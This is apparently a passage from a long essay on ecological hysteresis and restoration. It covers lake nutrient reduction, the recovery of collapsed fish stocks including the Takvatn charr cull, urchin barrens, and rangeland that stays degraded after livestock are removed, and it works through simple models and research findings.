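Bacteria turn much of the nitrogen in a lake into gas, which leaves far less to build up in the mud. After managers reduced the nitrogen load, nitrogen concentrations in lakes usually adjusted in less than five years.

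Most of the lakes improved. The water became clearer in 77 per cent of the shallow ones and 82 per cent of the deep ones, and fish catches fell in 82 per cent of those with data. The result for shallow lakes is less secure because over a third of them are Danish. Without the Danish lakes, the share that became clearer drops to 54 per cent, which is not statistically significant. The survey also does not show that these lakes had two stable states, because a lake with only one would show a similar delay while its sediment released the old phosphorus.

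Lake Søbygård in Denmark shows how long the phosphorus store can last. The lake covers 39 hectares, averages one metre deep, and renews its water every 18 to 27 days. The sewage works upstream began removing phosphorus in 1982, which cut the external load by about 80 per cent. Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues followed the lake for 18 years in *Cascading Trophic Interactions from Fish to Bacteria and Nutrients*. Summer phosphorus was between 0.9 and 1.6 milligrams per litre before the cut, and still between 0.4 and 1.0 afterwards.

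From 1983 to 1995, more phosphorus left the lake than entered it. The sediment released a net 1.9 to 5.4 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, almost as much as the 2 to 7 grams that still came from outside. This release had not begun to decline after 13 years, and the researchers expected the lake to need another decade to adjust. When a local slaughterhouse closed in 1987 and the nitrogen load fell, nitrogen in the water fell in proportion almost at once.

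The sediment released more phosphorus in years with more algae. This may be a feedback in which algae promote the release that feeds them, but the extra phosphorus could instead have caused the extra algae. Phosphorus does not explain all the changes in the lake. In 1978, before the cut, the water was clear to a depth of more than 1.2 metres in summer, probably because large water fleas were eating the algae. By 1984, two years after the cut, visibility was only 0.31 metres. Jeppesen and colleagues attribute most of the swings in algae to changes in the fish stock, which determined how many water fleas survived.

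### Reading the thresholds at Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe is a rare case where the loss and return of clear water can be compared in the same lake. Its stoneworts disappeared when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned when it fell below 0.10. The whole lake was clear only at 0.04 to 0.06. This pattern is expected of a lake with separate thresholds for collapse and recovery.

But the first two figures probably exaggerate the gap. Phosphorus was rising when the stoneworts died out, so if they took a few years to disappear, the level that caused their loss was lower than the level at which they were last seen. Phosphorus was falling when they returned, and they first had to build up a stock of spores and other propagules in the sediment, so conditions may have become suitable at a higher level than the one at which they spread. The model's response is also delayed. If the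 load falls evenly from 0.05 to zero over 100 units, x does not pass 0.96 until the load is down to about 0.009, less than half the true threshold.

The records from the 1960s are also partly reconstructed. Ibelings and colleagues estimated the early plant cover from counts of the birds that ate the plants, and the phosphorus level for 1967 from a different measure of pollution. Phosphorus in the water is also an imperfect measure of the driver, because it depends both on how much phosphorus the lake receives and on what happens to it in the lake.

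The delay at Lake Veluwe, unlike the one at Lake Søbygård, came mainly from stirred-up sediment. Winter flushing and the seepage of lake water towards the neighbouring polder limited internal loading. After the cut in 1979, suspended matter other than algae blocked more than four times as much light as the algae did. The whole lake therefore took 17 years to clear mostly because slower parts of the ecosystem had to change first. A run of severe winters in the mid-1980s helped to end cyanobacteria's dominance. In the mid-1990s, a smaller bream stock allowed stoneworts to spread into deeper water and zebra mussels, which filter algae from the water, to return.

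Now that the lake has recovered, it can probably tolerate more phosphorus than it could while recovering, so it need not stay below the recovery threshold for ever. Ibelings and colleagues think that 0.10 to 0.15 milligrams per litre should not destroy the clear state as long as managers look after the stoneworts, mussels and fish.

### What happens to the plants

Lower phosphorus does not guarantee that plants will return, and without them the clear state lacks its main support. Researchers could determine how plant abundance had changed in 15 of the 35 lakes. It had increased in eight, stayed the same in four and decreased in three. Some lakes gained no plants even though their water had become clearer.

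Hilt and colleagues studied shallow lakes in northern Europe that had lost most of their plants. In 21 of these, managers had reduced the nutrient load without doing anything inside the lake at that stage. Only six reached a stable clear state. The method's true success rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose lakes they already knew had recovered at least partially.

Many of the others settled into an intermediate condition, with clear water in spring and turbid water in summer. In the Müggelsee in Berlin, this condition lasted from 1990 to 2013. Phosphorus is lower in spring, and a few plants, mainly pondweeds, can sprout early from energy-rich tubers and complete their life cycle by early summer. The sediment then releases phosphorus, roughly doubling its concentration in the water. In the simulations, algae growing on the leaves shade the plants until they die back, and a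 bloom of floating algae follows. In deeper lakes, the pondweeds also cover too little of the bottom to hold back the algae. One lake, the Steinhuder Meer, returned to its fully turbid state about ten years after its plants reappeared.

The lakes that stayed clear all summer had about 0.05 milligrams of phosphorus per litre in both spring and summer. However, other changes may have helped clear at least four of the six. Crews removed fish from Wolderwijd, the fish communities of Lake Veluwe and the Galenbecker See changed, and quagga mussels, which filter algae from the water, invaded the Müggelsee at about the time it cleared. There is little evidence here that a lower load alone can keep a lake clear all summer within a few decades, though it often brings a lake to the intermediate state.

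### Should the cut be fast or gradual?

If the cut is permanent and ends below the recovery threshold, the model lake ends up clear however fast the cut is made, because no other stable state remains. A slower cut does keep the lake turbid for longer. x reaches 0.13 after 34 time units if the inflow stops at once, and after about 106 if the inflow falls evenly to zero over 100 units.

If the load ends up between the two thresholds, the speed of the cut doesn't affect the outcome. In the model, a turbid lake stays turbid at a load of 0.03 whether managers reach that load in a day or over a century. Real ecosystems have more variables, and some may respond to the rate of change itself, but none of the lake records described here tests this.

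Speed matters most when the cut might not last, for example because a budget could run out or a new government could relax the rules. The load then has to fall far enough below the threshold, and stay there long enough, for the lake to cross the basin boundary before the cut ends. A programme that lowers the load gradually spends much of its time above the threshold, where the turbid state still exists, and may end before it produces a lasting change.

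The sediment is another reason to act quickly. While the external load remains high, some of the incoming phosphorus settles in the sediment and will later delay recovery. How quickly managers can act depends on the source. A sewage works can start removing phosphorus within a year, as the one above Lake Søbygård did. Measures against runoff from farmland and scattered houses affect many stakeholders and can be slow (Fastner 2016).

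Some lakes cannot reach the recovery threshold, either because too much phosphorus comes from sources that nobody can close or because, as in the model with b below 0.5, the water would stay turbid even if phosphorus inputs stopped completely. Janse and colleagues recommend cutting nutrients where the load is clearly above the collapse threshold. Where the load is between the two thresholds, they also consider forcing a switch through the food web or raising the thresholds, for example by changing the lake's shape or water flow.

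## Why do some fish stocks stay low after fishing stops?

Fishing is a driver that managers can cut almost to zero within a season by closing the fishery. If fishing alone keeps a stock low, the stock should then grow back. Some stocks have done so, but others have stayed low for decades.

### A mixed record

In *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes*, Hutchings (2000) studied 90 stocks after long declines. Many, including cod and haddock, had recovered little or not at all up to 15 years after losing 45 to 99 per cent of their spawning fish. Herring and related species, which mature early, were a possible exception. In *Marine Fish Population Collapses*, Hutchings and Reynolds (2004) found a similar pattern in more than 230 populations, whose breeding numbers had fallen by a median of 83 per cent. They concluded that reducing fishing is necessary for recovery but often not enough.

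Neubauer and colleagues (2013), in *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations*, were more optimistic. They studied 153 stocks that had fallen below half of their target size, the size that supports the largest sustainable catch. Some had done so more than once, giving 184 cases. They used a statistical model to estimate how long a stock takes to return to the target, including data from stocks that had not yet recovered. A stock with an average growth rate and fishing history could generally recover within ten years if it had not collapsed and managers quickly cut fishing to below the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch. They counted a stock as collapsed if it had fallen below a fifth of the target.

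These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hutchings, who also co-wrote the 2013 study, described stocks after steep declines. The ten-year figure applies to milder declines followed by a prompt cut in fishing, which few stocks have had. Of the 62 stocks that were still depleted, only 23 per cent were being fished below the maximum sustainable rate, and a third had collapsed. Neubauer and colleagues also expect collapsed stocks to recover slowly and unpredictably. Their extreme case is the Atlantic halibut of Georges Bank and the Gulf of Maine, which spent about a century at roughly 1 per cent of its target size before it began to rebuild.

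Slow recovery doesn't by itself show that a stock is stuck. In the simplest model of a fishery, a stock of size B changes at the rate

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − FB

where K is the unfished size, r is the growth rate per fish when the stock is very small, and F is the fishing rate. This model has no trap, because growth per fish is highest when fish are scarcest. The target is K/2 and the maximum sustainable fishing rate is r/2. With r = 0.43 a year, the average in the 2013 study, the times to reach the target are as follows.

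| Starting size, as a share of the target | Years with no fishing | Years with fishing at 80 per cent of the maximum sustainable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| 20 per cent | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 per cent | 12.3 | 24.8 |

A stock can stay below its target for 25 years simply because it started very low and boats kept catching some of it. If boats fish at exactly the maximum sustainable rate, a modelled stock approaches the target but never reaches it, and a real stock would need some good years to reach it. This may be why moderate fishing makes recovery so hard to predict. Neubauer and colleagues estimate that raising fishing from zero to the maximum sustainable rate increases the median recovery time only from 5 to 8 years, but widens the middle half of the predictions from 3–10 years to 5–27 years.

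Stocks that had been moderately overfished for more than 50 years tended to recover faster than stocks depleted within 30 years, perhaps because the fish had come to mature earlier. Very intense fishing over a long period seemed to slow recovery, but it was rare.

### Northern cod

Northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, is the best-known stock that failed to recover on schedule. It collapsed around 1990, and in July 1992 the Canadian government closed the commercial fishery, initially for two years. The closure put tens of thousands of people out of work, according to *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance and prospects for rebuilding*.

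The ban was never complete. Canada allowed a small inshore commercial fishery from 1998 to 2002 and another from 2006, and residents could catch some cod for food. The stock stayed very low for more than a decade, grew from the mid-2000s, and levelled off after about 2016. In 2023 government scientists revised their assessment method and lowered the limit below which they consider the stock at risk of serious harm. This put the stock above the limit, in what Canada calls the cautious zone. The government reopened the commercial fishery in June 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, compared with a peak catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. The reopening is weak evidence that the stock has recovered, because it followed the lowering of the limit as well as some real growth.

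Continued catches probably slowed the recovery, since even a few thousand tonnes can be a large share of a very small stock. The water was also unusually cold in the early 1990s, and the cod's main prey, a small fish called capelin, collapsed at about the same time as the cod. Any of these could delay recovery without creating a second stable state.

The stock grew after the mid-2000s without a deliberate shock, which is evidence against a trap that would hold it down under any conditions. There could still have been a trap that weakened as conditions improved. But a stock that was growing slowly in a poor environment, with no trap, could have followed much the same path, and the history of this one stock is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

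### How a small stock could trap itself

In the Allee effect, which fisheries scientists also call depensation, population growth per fish falls as a stock becomes small. The simple fishery model assumes the opposite. The effect can happen if scattered fish spawn less successfully, or if predators take a larger share of the young when there are fewer young. If the effect is weak, growth stays positive and the stock recovers slowly. A strong effect makes growth negative below a certain stock size, which is then a basin boundary, and a stock below it shrinks even if nobody fishes.

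A weak Allee effect can also produce a trap if something else is killing fish. Suppose that growth per fish each year is

0.43 × (1 − N) × N/(N + 0.1)

where N is the stock as a share of its unfished size. The last factor is the Allee effect, which halves growth per fish at N = 0.1. Growth is still positive at every size below the unfished one, so the stock can recover from any low level. Now add deaths at a rate of 0.10 a year. A stock below 3 per cent of its unfished size shrinks towards zero, while a larger one settles at 74 per cent. If the extra death rate is 0.15, the boundary rises to 6 per cent, and at 0.20 it rises to 11 per cent.

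Extra deaths have the same effect in the equation whether nets, seals or cold water cause them. Continued catches and a poor environment are alternative explanations to the Allee effect, but each can also turn a harmless Allee effect into a trap. The bad state in this example is extinction, however, so a stock can stay low without dying out only if something else supports it, such as fish arriving from neighbouring stocks.

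Direct evidence for the Allee effect, or depensation, is limited. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance* discusses an earlier statistical survey that found it to be uncommon. Such a survey could miss the effect, because few stocks have been both small enough to show it and well enough monitored. Hutchings and Reynolds list the Allee effect as one of several possible causes of slow recovery, along with damaged habitat, changes in the mix of species, and genetic effects of fishing.

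Walters and Kitchell proposed in 2001 that other species could create an Allee effect in a large predator. Adult predators eat smaller fish, and those smaller fish eat the predator's young or compete with them for food. Plentiful adults keep the smaller fish scarce, which helps their own young survive. Walters and Kitchell called this cultivation. If fishing removes the adults, another self-reinforcing loop begins, in which the smaller fish multiply and fewer young predators survive to replace the adults.

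A fishing ban protects the remaining adult predators but leaves the smaller fish in place. If this loop keeps the predator scarce, managers might do better to remove some of the smaller fish, even though the predator eats them.

### Culling the prey at Takvatn

Takvatn is a nutrient-poor lake in northern Norway, 15 square kilometres in area and up to 80 metres deep. Brown trout were once its only fish. In the 1920s people set as many as 150 nets at a time and took 200 to 300 kilograms a night, until few trout were left. In 1930 they released about 40 Arctic charr, a relative of the trout, from a nearby lake. Charr fishing was good for some years, but by 1980 the lake was full of small, thin charr and the trout had almost disappeared.

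*Takvatnprosjektet* (Amundsen, Smalås and colleagues, 2015) describes two attempts to fix this by adding fish. In 1950 local people introduced sticklebacks as food for the trout and charr, but the sticklebacks competed with them instead. Between 1975 and 1980 they tried the obvious shock, which was to add the predators the lake lacked. They released several thousand young trout every year, from a strain known for eating charr. This failed. These trout switch to eating fish once they are longer than about 25 centimetres, but food was so short that the few recaptured trout were far below that size.

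From 1984 to 1989, local people worked with university researchers to remove charr instead. Crews set traps baited with cod roe and released any large fish they caught. They removed 666,000 charr weighing 31.3 tonnes, or about 21 kilograms per hectare. That is roughly a tenth of what seemed necessary to clear the much more productive Danish lakes. By 1989, charr density in the shallows was about a fifth of its original level. Crews removed a smaller number in 1990 and 1991.

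The trout began to increase in 1990, and their numbers stayed roughly constant from 1992 to 2006. Scientific American reported that the population had grown about 30-fold. A nearby lake without a cull showed no such recovery, and neither temperature nor nutrients changed at Takvatn during the study. In *Culling prey promotes predator recovery*, Persson, Amundsen and colleagues (2007) interpreted the lake before and after the cull as two alternative stable states. One treated lake and one comparison lake are a small sample, but few experiments on stable states have involved a whole lake or lasted as long.

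### Why removing prey helped the predator

Takvatn had plenty of charr before the cull, but few that trout could eat. The older charr had almost stopped growing at about 20 centimetres. They put their spare energy into breeding and ate the food that young charr needed, so few young survived. The survivors mostly lived in deep water, away from the trout, and the adults in the shallows were too big for the undersized trout to swallow.

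Removing adult charr roughly doubled the food intake of those that remained. More young charr survived, and many moved into the shallows, where the trout could catch them. The trout grew faster on this diet. Their feeding also thinned the charr population, which left more food for the remaining charr and let them produce more young, so the supply of small charr increased.

This case differs slightly from the cultivation effect, which depends on prey harming the predator's young. Persson and colleagues, in *Density-dependent interactions in an Arctic char* (2013), looked for such harm in the monitoring data. Trout 10 to 40 centimetres long were not in worse condition in years with more charr. Large trout were in better condition when they encountered more small charr, although this result depended on two data points. They concluded that competition among charr and predation by trout were together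 enough to explain the two states.

Amundsen and colleagues give competition with charr a larger role, and the failure of the trout releases supports their view. The two accounts may apply to different periods. Persson and colleagues suspect that charr suppressed trout through competition before the cull, but trout were too scarce to provide data to test this. Takvatn is therefore good evidence that abundant prey can keep a predator rare, but weaker evidence for the cultivation effect as Walters and Kitchell described it.

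### Why one cull was enough

The cull might have failed if it had ended sooner. The average charr in the traps weighed 61 grams in 1984 but 35 grams in 1987, because by then the catch was mainly young fish born after the adults had been thinned out. These young fish could soon have filled the lake again if the crews had stopped, but they kept fishing until they had thinned out the new generations too. The cull lasted six years, which is long for a shock and about as long as a charr took to mature in the crowded lake, but the change lasted for several generations after the crews stopped.

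Charr numbers rose for a few years after the cull, levelled off, and then fell again from about 2000 as trout became more common. Large trout ate small charr, and large charr also ate some of the small charr and competed with the rest. Through 2014, charr density stayed at 20 to 30 per cent of its level before the cull, and trout made up about half the catch in the shallows. Ten-year-old charr weighed almost a kilogram, compared with 90 grams in 1980. Indrebø (2023), in *Long-Term Effects on Somatic Growth, Life History Traits and Population Biology*, found that the charr population's new mix of ages and sizes had lasted for more than three decades.

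Crews had to remove fish a second time at Lake Væng, but not at Takvatn, where the cull brought back a predator that could keep fish numbers down.

Managers also kept fishing pressure on the trout low. They banned nets during the cull, and from the mid-1990s allowed them only in July and with a mesh of at most 22 millimetres, which large fish mostly avoid. The cull did not need repeating, but it was not the only measure, and nobody knows whether the trout would have lasted if heavy fishing had resumed. Amundsen and colleagues consider the new state vulnerable. The trout have few streams to spawn in, and returning the lake to its crowded state would take much less effort than getting it out did.

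A single campaign may not be enough in every lake. *Long‐term ecological studies in northern lakes* also covers Stuorajavri, another Norwegian lake, where crews removed 153 tonnes of stunted whitefish in two campaigns (1981–83 and 2002–04).

Innovations-report's *Predator fish populations recover with fishing away its prey* describes a proposal, prompted by Takvatn, that catching capelin might help a collapsed Atlantic cod stock by changing the sizes of the capelin that remain. This would make sense if the capelin were crowded and stunted, as the charr were at Takvatn. But capelin have been scarce off Newfoundland since the early 1990s, so a cull there would be more likely to deprive the cod of food. Managers would first have to show that the prey is overcrowded, which was easy at Takvatn but would be much harder in an open ocean.

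### Sea urchins and kelp

On rocky coasts, fishing can also have a lasting effect on species that boats do not catch. Lobsters and large fish eat sea urchins, which graze on kelp. Where people catch too many of these predators, urchins can multiply and strip the kelp, leaving bare rock that ecologists call an urchin barren.

*Global regime shift dynamics of catastrophic sea urchin overgrazing* (Ling et al., 2015) combined surveys and experiments from 13 reef systems around the world. The weight of urchins per square metre at which kelp disappeared was about ten times the weight at which it returned. Because of this hysteresis, a fishing ban that let predators recover and halve the number of urchins could still leave the reef bare.

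Urchins can persist on a barren after destroying most of their food. *Density‐dependent feedbacks, hysteresis, and demography of overgrazing sea urchins* (2019) compared five populations of an Australian urchin, two in kelp beds and three on barrens, and found that the urchins grew more slowly where kelp was scarce. But the shortage does not reliably reduce their numbers enough for the kelp to return.

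For the kelp, the amount of urchins is the driver, and the figures from Ling and colleagues imply that it must fall about 90 per cent below the level that caused the collapse before the kelp can recover. For the reef as a whole, urchin numbers are part of the state, so divers who remove urchins give it a shock. As at Takvatn, the effect is more likely to last if predators then keep the numbers down. Those predators must also be large enough to eat the remaining urchins, and a lobster population may need many years without heavy fishing to produce lobsters that large.

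## What restores degraded rangeland when removing livestock is not enough?

Ranchers can remove livestock as quickly as governments can close a fishery, with similarly mixed results. *Opportunistic management for rangelands not at equilibrium* (Westoby, Walker and Noy-Meir, 1989) lists studies of desert shrubland and grassland in which the vegetation did not change after livestock were removed. In others, it changed in an unexpected direction or grew denser with much the same species.

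### How grassland turns into shrubland or bare soil

In many dry grasslands, fire keeps shrubs out by killing their seedlings, while the grasses grow back and fuel the next fire. Livestock eat the grass, so fires become rarer and more shrub seedlings survive. Once established, the shrubs take water from the grass, leaving it too thin to carry a fire. This loop reinforces itself, like the one between plants and turbidity in a lake. Removing livestock may not break it, because the shrubs go on suppressing the grass that fuels fires.

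A different feedback loop can also keep the soil bare. Rain in dry regions often falls in short, heavy showers, and plants help it soak in. Where plants have been lost, and especially where hooves have compacted the ground, more water runs off and carries soil and nutrients with it, leaving less water and fewer nutrients for the remaining plants. Rietkerk and van de Koppel (1997) showed in a model that this kind of loop can make a grazed system collapse, which fits observations of grassland that stays degraded.

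The land may also have run out of grass seed. If none arrives from nearby, this can keep the land degraded as firmly as a feedback would, although it is not one. Sowing could solve the problem if the soil still holds enough water for seedlings.

Suding and Hobbs (2009), in *Threshold models in restoration and conservation*, describe a scheme many land managers find useful, in which land crosses two thresholds as it degrades. At the first, its species and their interactions change, as when shrubs replace grass. At the second, after further damage, the site itself changes, for example through severe erosion. This second change is harder to reverse. Suding and Hobbs also warn that managers often adopt such models without checking whether their land has thresholds.

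### Grazing alone can create a trap

In *Stability of Grazing Systems*, Noy-Meir (1975) showed that a pasture can have two stable states even without fire or erosion. The model tracks only the amount of green vegetation and keeps the number of animals fixed. Vegetation changes by the difference between growth and consumption. Growth is slow when few leaves catch the light, fastest at an intermediate amount of vegetation, and zero when the plants are so dense that shading and crowding cancel it out. Each animal eats more as vegetation increases, until it is full.

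The argument rests on a graph that plots the growth and consumption of vegetation against the amount of vegetation. As vegetation increases, growth rises and then falls, while consumption rises steeply and then flattens. Vegetation increases where growth is higher and declines where consumption is higher. For some herd sizes, the curves cross three times. The right-hand crossing is a stable state with plentiful grass, and the left-hand crossing is a stable state with sparse grass, which survives because animals cannot reach the roots and lowest shoots. The middle crossing is the basin boundary, and just below it the herd eats the sparse leaves faster than they can grow.

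Adding animals raises the consumption curve, and past a threshold the pasture collapses to sparse grass. Animals can still eat their fill on fairly thin pasture, so they may stay in good condition until shortly before the collapse. Plant cover is therefore a better warning sign than the condition of the animals.

Whether resting a pasture helps also depends on which side of the boundary the grass is on. Rest may carry sparse grass across the boundary, but where grass is plentiful, alternating rest with heavier grazing risks pushing it across in the other direction. Noy-Meir found that this agreed with a review of grazing trials, in which such rotation often helped degraded range but usually lowered production on range in good condition.

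Direct evidence for the model came mostly from sown pastures. In Morley's trial of sheep at three stocking rates, paddocks given the same treatment sometimes ended up with either heavy or light sheep and few in between. Each treatment had only three paddocks, so this is suggestive at best. Noy-Meir combined six measured growth curves with three measured consumption curves, and 5 of the 18 combinations clearly gave an abrupt threshold. Evidence from open range was much more limited, and a change in the mix of species could have produced the same patterns.

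If the herd is removed completely, consumption falls to zero and the modelled pasture always recovers. The model can therefore explain why reducing the herd may not be enough, but not why land stays degraded for decades with no livestock on it. Explaining that requires one of the other mechanisms, or wild animals that keep eating the seedlings.

### Events that move land between states

Range managers traditionally rated land on a single scale from poor to excellent condition. In this view, grazing pushed land down the scale and natural succession pushed it up, so a manager could hold it at any point by choosing the right stocking rate. Westoby and colleagues proposed replacing the scale with a state-and-transition model, which lists the conditions in which a piece of land can persist and the events that move it from one to another. The model includes the weather and how often suitable weather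 occurs.

They chose the states to be useful to managers, so a state need not be stable in the strict sense, and some are explicitly temporary. Their entry for semi-arid grassland in eastern Australia, where shrubs can take over, illustrates the method.

| Change | What causes it | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Grassland fills with shrub seedlings | Two or more very wet years, 2–5 times a century | No practical measure listed |
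| Seedlings grow into dense shrubland | 10–20 years without an effective fire | Fire, or competition from grass |
| Shrubland burns, leaving resprouts and seedlings | Fire after enough rain to grow fuel, 2–30 times a century | Grazing off the fuel, or fire suppression |
| Burnt land becomes grassland | Another fire before the shrubs recover | Grazing off the fuel |
| Burnt land becomes shrubland again | About 5 years if shrubs resprout, 10–15 if they must rebuild a store of seed | Another fire |

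In this example, a herd that is harmless in most years can do lasting damage in the year after heavy rain by eating the fuel for a fire that would have killed the shrub seedlings. Removing livestock helps mainly by making that fire possible. But the rancher must then burn forage that the animals could have eaten, and owners of land already covered in shrubs are often least able to afford that loss.

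Removing only some of the livestock can worsen the degradation. In South African tall grassland, when stocking is light, animals pick out the palatable grasses and the unpalatable ones take over. Westoby and colleagues suggest that short bursts of very heavy grazing, or burning, followed by a near-complete rest from grazing, might restore the palatable grasses faster than destocking. They add that nobody knew how much heavy grazing would weaken the unpalatable grasses without destroying the palatable ones.

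Their general advice was to act strongly but rarely, for example by removing all livestock about once a decade when conditions call for it. They acknowledged that this would be difficult in practice because all the ranches in a region tend to have good or dangerous years at the same time, so many owners would need help at once.

### After decades without livestock

The San Simon Valley in Arizona was once grassland, but unpalatable shrubs replaced much of the grass after livestock arrived in the early 1900s. *Timescale of perennial grass recovery in desertified arid grasslands following livestock removal* (Valone, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) covers two exclosures there (areas fenced to keep livestock out), one dating from 1977 and the other, six kilometres away, from 1958. In the summer of 1997, the researchers measured plants along matching lines on both sides of each fence.

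After 20 years without livestock, the vegetation inside the newer exclosure did not differ from that on the grazed land outside. After 39 years, the older exclosure had much more perennial grass than the land around it. This included black grama, the typical grass of the region's former grasslands. The older exclosure also had less snakeweed, a small shrub.

The difference between the exclosures is more likely due to a long delay in recovery than to differences between the sites, because earlier surveys had found little change in the older exclosure after 19 years. Measurements that ended after two decades would have suggested that the shrubland was permanent. Site differences remain a possible explanation, though, because there was only one exclosure of each age.

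Allington and Valone (2010) point out in *Reversal of desertification* that the standard models, in which poor soil or lack of water keeps grass from returning, cannot explain such recoveries. One proposal is that compacted soil slowly loosens once the livestock are gone, so more rain soaks in. The feedback that keeps grass from returning would then be real but would weaken over decades, much as a lake's sediment gradually releases its stored phosphorus.

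Grass can recover while shrubs remain. *Differences in population size structures characterize grass response to long-term livestock removal*, a study of desert grassland, found more native grass in exclosures than on grazed land, but no difference in woody cover. Recovery can also take longer than the San Simon exclosures suggest. *Slow recovery in desert perennial vegetation following prolonged human disturbance* (2004) reports that perennial plants returned exceptionally slowly on Tumamoc Hill in Arizona, which has had no livestock since 1907.

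The Jornada Experimental Range in New Mexico has one of the longest records. In 1938, government scientists fenced livestock out of two sites where creosotebush had replaced grass, and marked out 16 plots at each. They cut the shrubs by hand on half the plots, and again after each survey, and left the shrubs standing on the other half. *Long Term Dynamics of a Degraded Arid Shrub Land* (Havstad, Peters and Murray, 2003) reports how many plots contained any black grama.

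| Year | Shrubs cut (16 plots) | Shrubs left (16 plots) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 16 | 14 |
| 1947 | 16 | 13 |
| 1960 | 5 | 4 |
| 1967 | 7 | 2 |
| 2001 | 9 | 6 |

A severe drought in the 1950s eliminated the grass from most plots, whether or not they still had shrubs. Where the shrubs remained, fewer plots had black grama after 63 years without livestock than at the start. Excluding livestock did not protect the grass from drought or bring it back promptly afterwards. None of the plots was grazed, so the experiment cannot show whether continued grazing would have been worse.

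### Clearing and burning the shrubs

Havstad and colleagues found that repeated cutting at Jornada increased the cover of perennial grasses, but the difference took at least 50 years to become clear. The gain was also small and uneven. In 2001, seven of eight cut plots at one site contained black grama, compared with three of eight uncut plots. At the other site, two cut plots and three uncut plots contained it. Only one of these nine cut plots had as much as 1 per cent of its ground covered by the base of the plants.

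Differences in seed supply may explain part of the unevenness. At the site where cutting seemed to help, black grama had survived beside small stream channels to the north. It returned to the plots near the channels, while plots at the southern end still had none. Cutting removed a competitor but couldn't supply seed, and the researchers think seed dispersal was probably the main limit on recovery.

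Machines and herbicides can clear shrubs faster than hand tools, but they are often too expensive for large areas. Fire costs less, but ordinary prescribed fires are too mild to kill many established shrubs. Managers light these fires in safe weather, when the flames are low, and many shrubs resprout from buds near the ground.

Twidwell and colleagues (2016) tested whether extreme fire could stop land from becoming closed shrubland, which ordinary burning had failed to do. They burned land during drought, to produce much hotter fires, in two parts of the southern Great Plains, one humid and one semi-arid, where resprouting shrubs were taking over grassland. Afterwards the burned areas had 35 to 55 per cent fewer of these shrubs than unburned ones. The fires killed shrubs of all sizes, and few new ones became established. However, roughly half the shrubs remained, so without further burning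 they could spread again.

Later work suggests that heat matters more than drought. *Prosopis glandulosa persistence is facilitated by differential* (2022) found that high-energy fires reduced the survival and resprouting of honey mesquite trees even in years of normal rainfall. According to Texas A&M AgriLife, the fire has to heat the base of the plant for several minutes, which usually requires heavy woody fuel such as juniper or piles of brush. Digging soil away from the base before the fire reduced resprouting in the first season, but the benefit was gone by the second year.

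Shrubs and trees that cannot resprout are easier to remove. Intense fire kills eastern redcedar, one such tree, and increases the growth of grasses and other herbs. *High-intensity fire supports restoration of grassland species richness and community composition following* (2025) found that burning redcedar woodland this way also helped the grassland's mix of species recover.

A single intense fire is a shock, while regular burning restores the process that once kept shrubs out. *Woody plant reinvasion* cites evidence that turning woodland back into grassland takes more extreme fire than keeping grassland open, as expected if the fire feedback produces hysteresis. After one dangerous burn, milder fires might be enough to keep shrubs out. Those fires still need grass as fuel. If livestock eat the new grass, or people put out every fire, the surviving shrubs can take over within 5 to 15 years,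 the range Westoby and colleagues estimated for Australia. Nobody had yet tested whether the threshold for trees to invade a restored grassland is the same as for the original one.

### Waiting for a wet year

In dry regions, the effect of an intervention can depend on the weather. *El Niño as a Window of Opportunity for the Restoration of Degraded Arid Ecosystems* (Holmgren and Scheffer, 2001) proposed using rare wet periods to restore vegetation. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that typically recurs every three to six years, brings heavy rain to some dry regions and drought to others. The regions that get rain can receive four to ten times their usual amount in an El Niño year.

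*Facing the Desertification Challenge in a Climatically Fluctuating World* (Holmgren, 2003) explains that more water raises the level of grazing at which degraded vegetation can recover. A modest cut in grazing that would achieve nothing in a dry year may therefore be enough in a wet one. If the new vegetation becomes dense enough, it can persist in ordinary years.

A version of Noy-Meir's model makes this concrete. Let V be the amount of vegetation, as a share of the ungrazed maximum, and suppose that

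dV/dt = gV(1 − V) − cV²/(V² + 0.01)

where g is the growth rate of sparse plants and c is the most that the herd can eat. With g = 1 and c = 0.25, there is a degraded state at V = 0.05, a boundary at 0.37 and a productive state at 0.58. The degraded state disappears only when c falls below about 0.18 times g. In an ordinary year a 20 per cent cut in the herd, to c = 0.20, is not enough. Nor is a wet year that raises g to 1.3 while the herd stays the same. Together they remove the degraded state, and the vegetation begins to recover.

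Like a temporary cut in a lake's load, the wet spell must last until the system crosses the boundary, here at V = 0.37. With these values, that takes about nine units of time, where one unit is the time sparse, ungrazed plants take to multiply by 2.7 under ordinary rainfall. A single wet year is long enough only if a unit is no longer than about six weeks. Removing the whole herd would take V across the boundary in only 2.5 units, even under ordinary rainfall. This result assumes that plants always grow when nothing eats them, but in Holmgren and Scheffer's account, a year can be so dry that even excluding all grazers has no effect.

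Holmgren, López and colleagues (2006) tested the idea on native trees in Peru and Chile (*Herbivory and plant growth rate determine the success of El Niño Southern Oscillation-driven tree establishment*). The wood of Peruvian trees showed that, over the previous two decades, about twice as many had established in an average El Niño year as in other years. The researchers found no such link in Chile. They then watered young trees to imitate a wet El Niño year and fenced small animals out of some plots.

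In the Chilean experiment, nine-month-old nursery trees were planted after an attempt to sow seed had failed. All the fenced trees survived for six months, but only 3.6 per cent of the unfenced ones did, mainly because introduced rabbits and hares ate them. After almost two years, only 0.3 per cent of the unfenced trees were still alive. Two-week-old seedlings did far worse than the older trees, even behind fences. After a year, none had survived with less than 500 millimetres of water, and only 8 per cent had with more.

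In Peru, lizards reduced seedling survival to 31 per cent on unfenced plots. In a separate fenced trial, more than 85 per cent of seedlings survived six months with only 27 millimetres of natural rain, and extra water made no significant difference.

The Chilean results fit the hypothesis fairly well, because young seedlings needed both an exceptionally wet year and protection. The Peruvian results fit less well, because protection worked without a wet year. Neither experiment tested whether the trees could survive after the fences came down, or whether a patch of young trees could grow into a self-sustaining forest. Sitters, Holmgren and colleagues later evaluated early attempts to reforest dry parts of South America, and concluded in *Rainfall-Tuned Management Facilitates Dry Forest Recovery* (2012) that matching the work to the rainfall helps.

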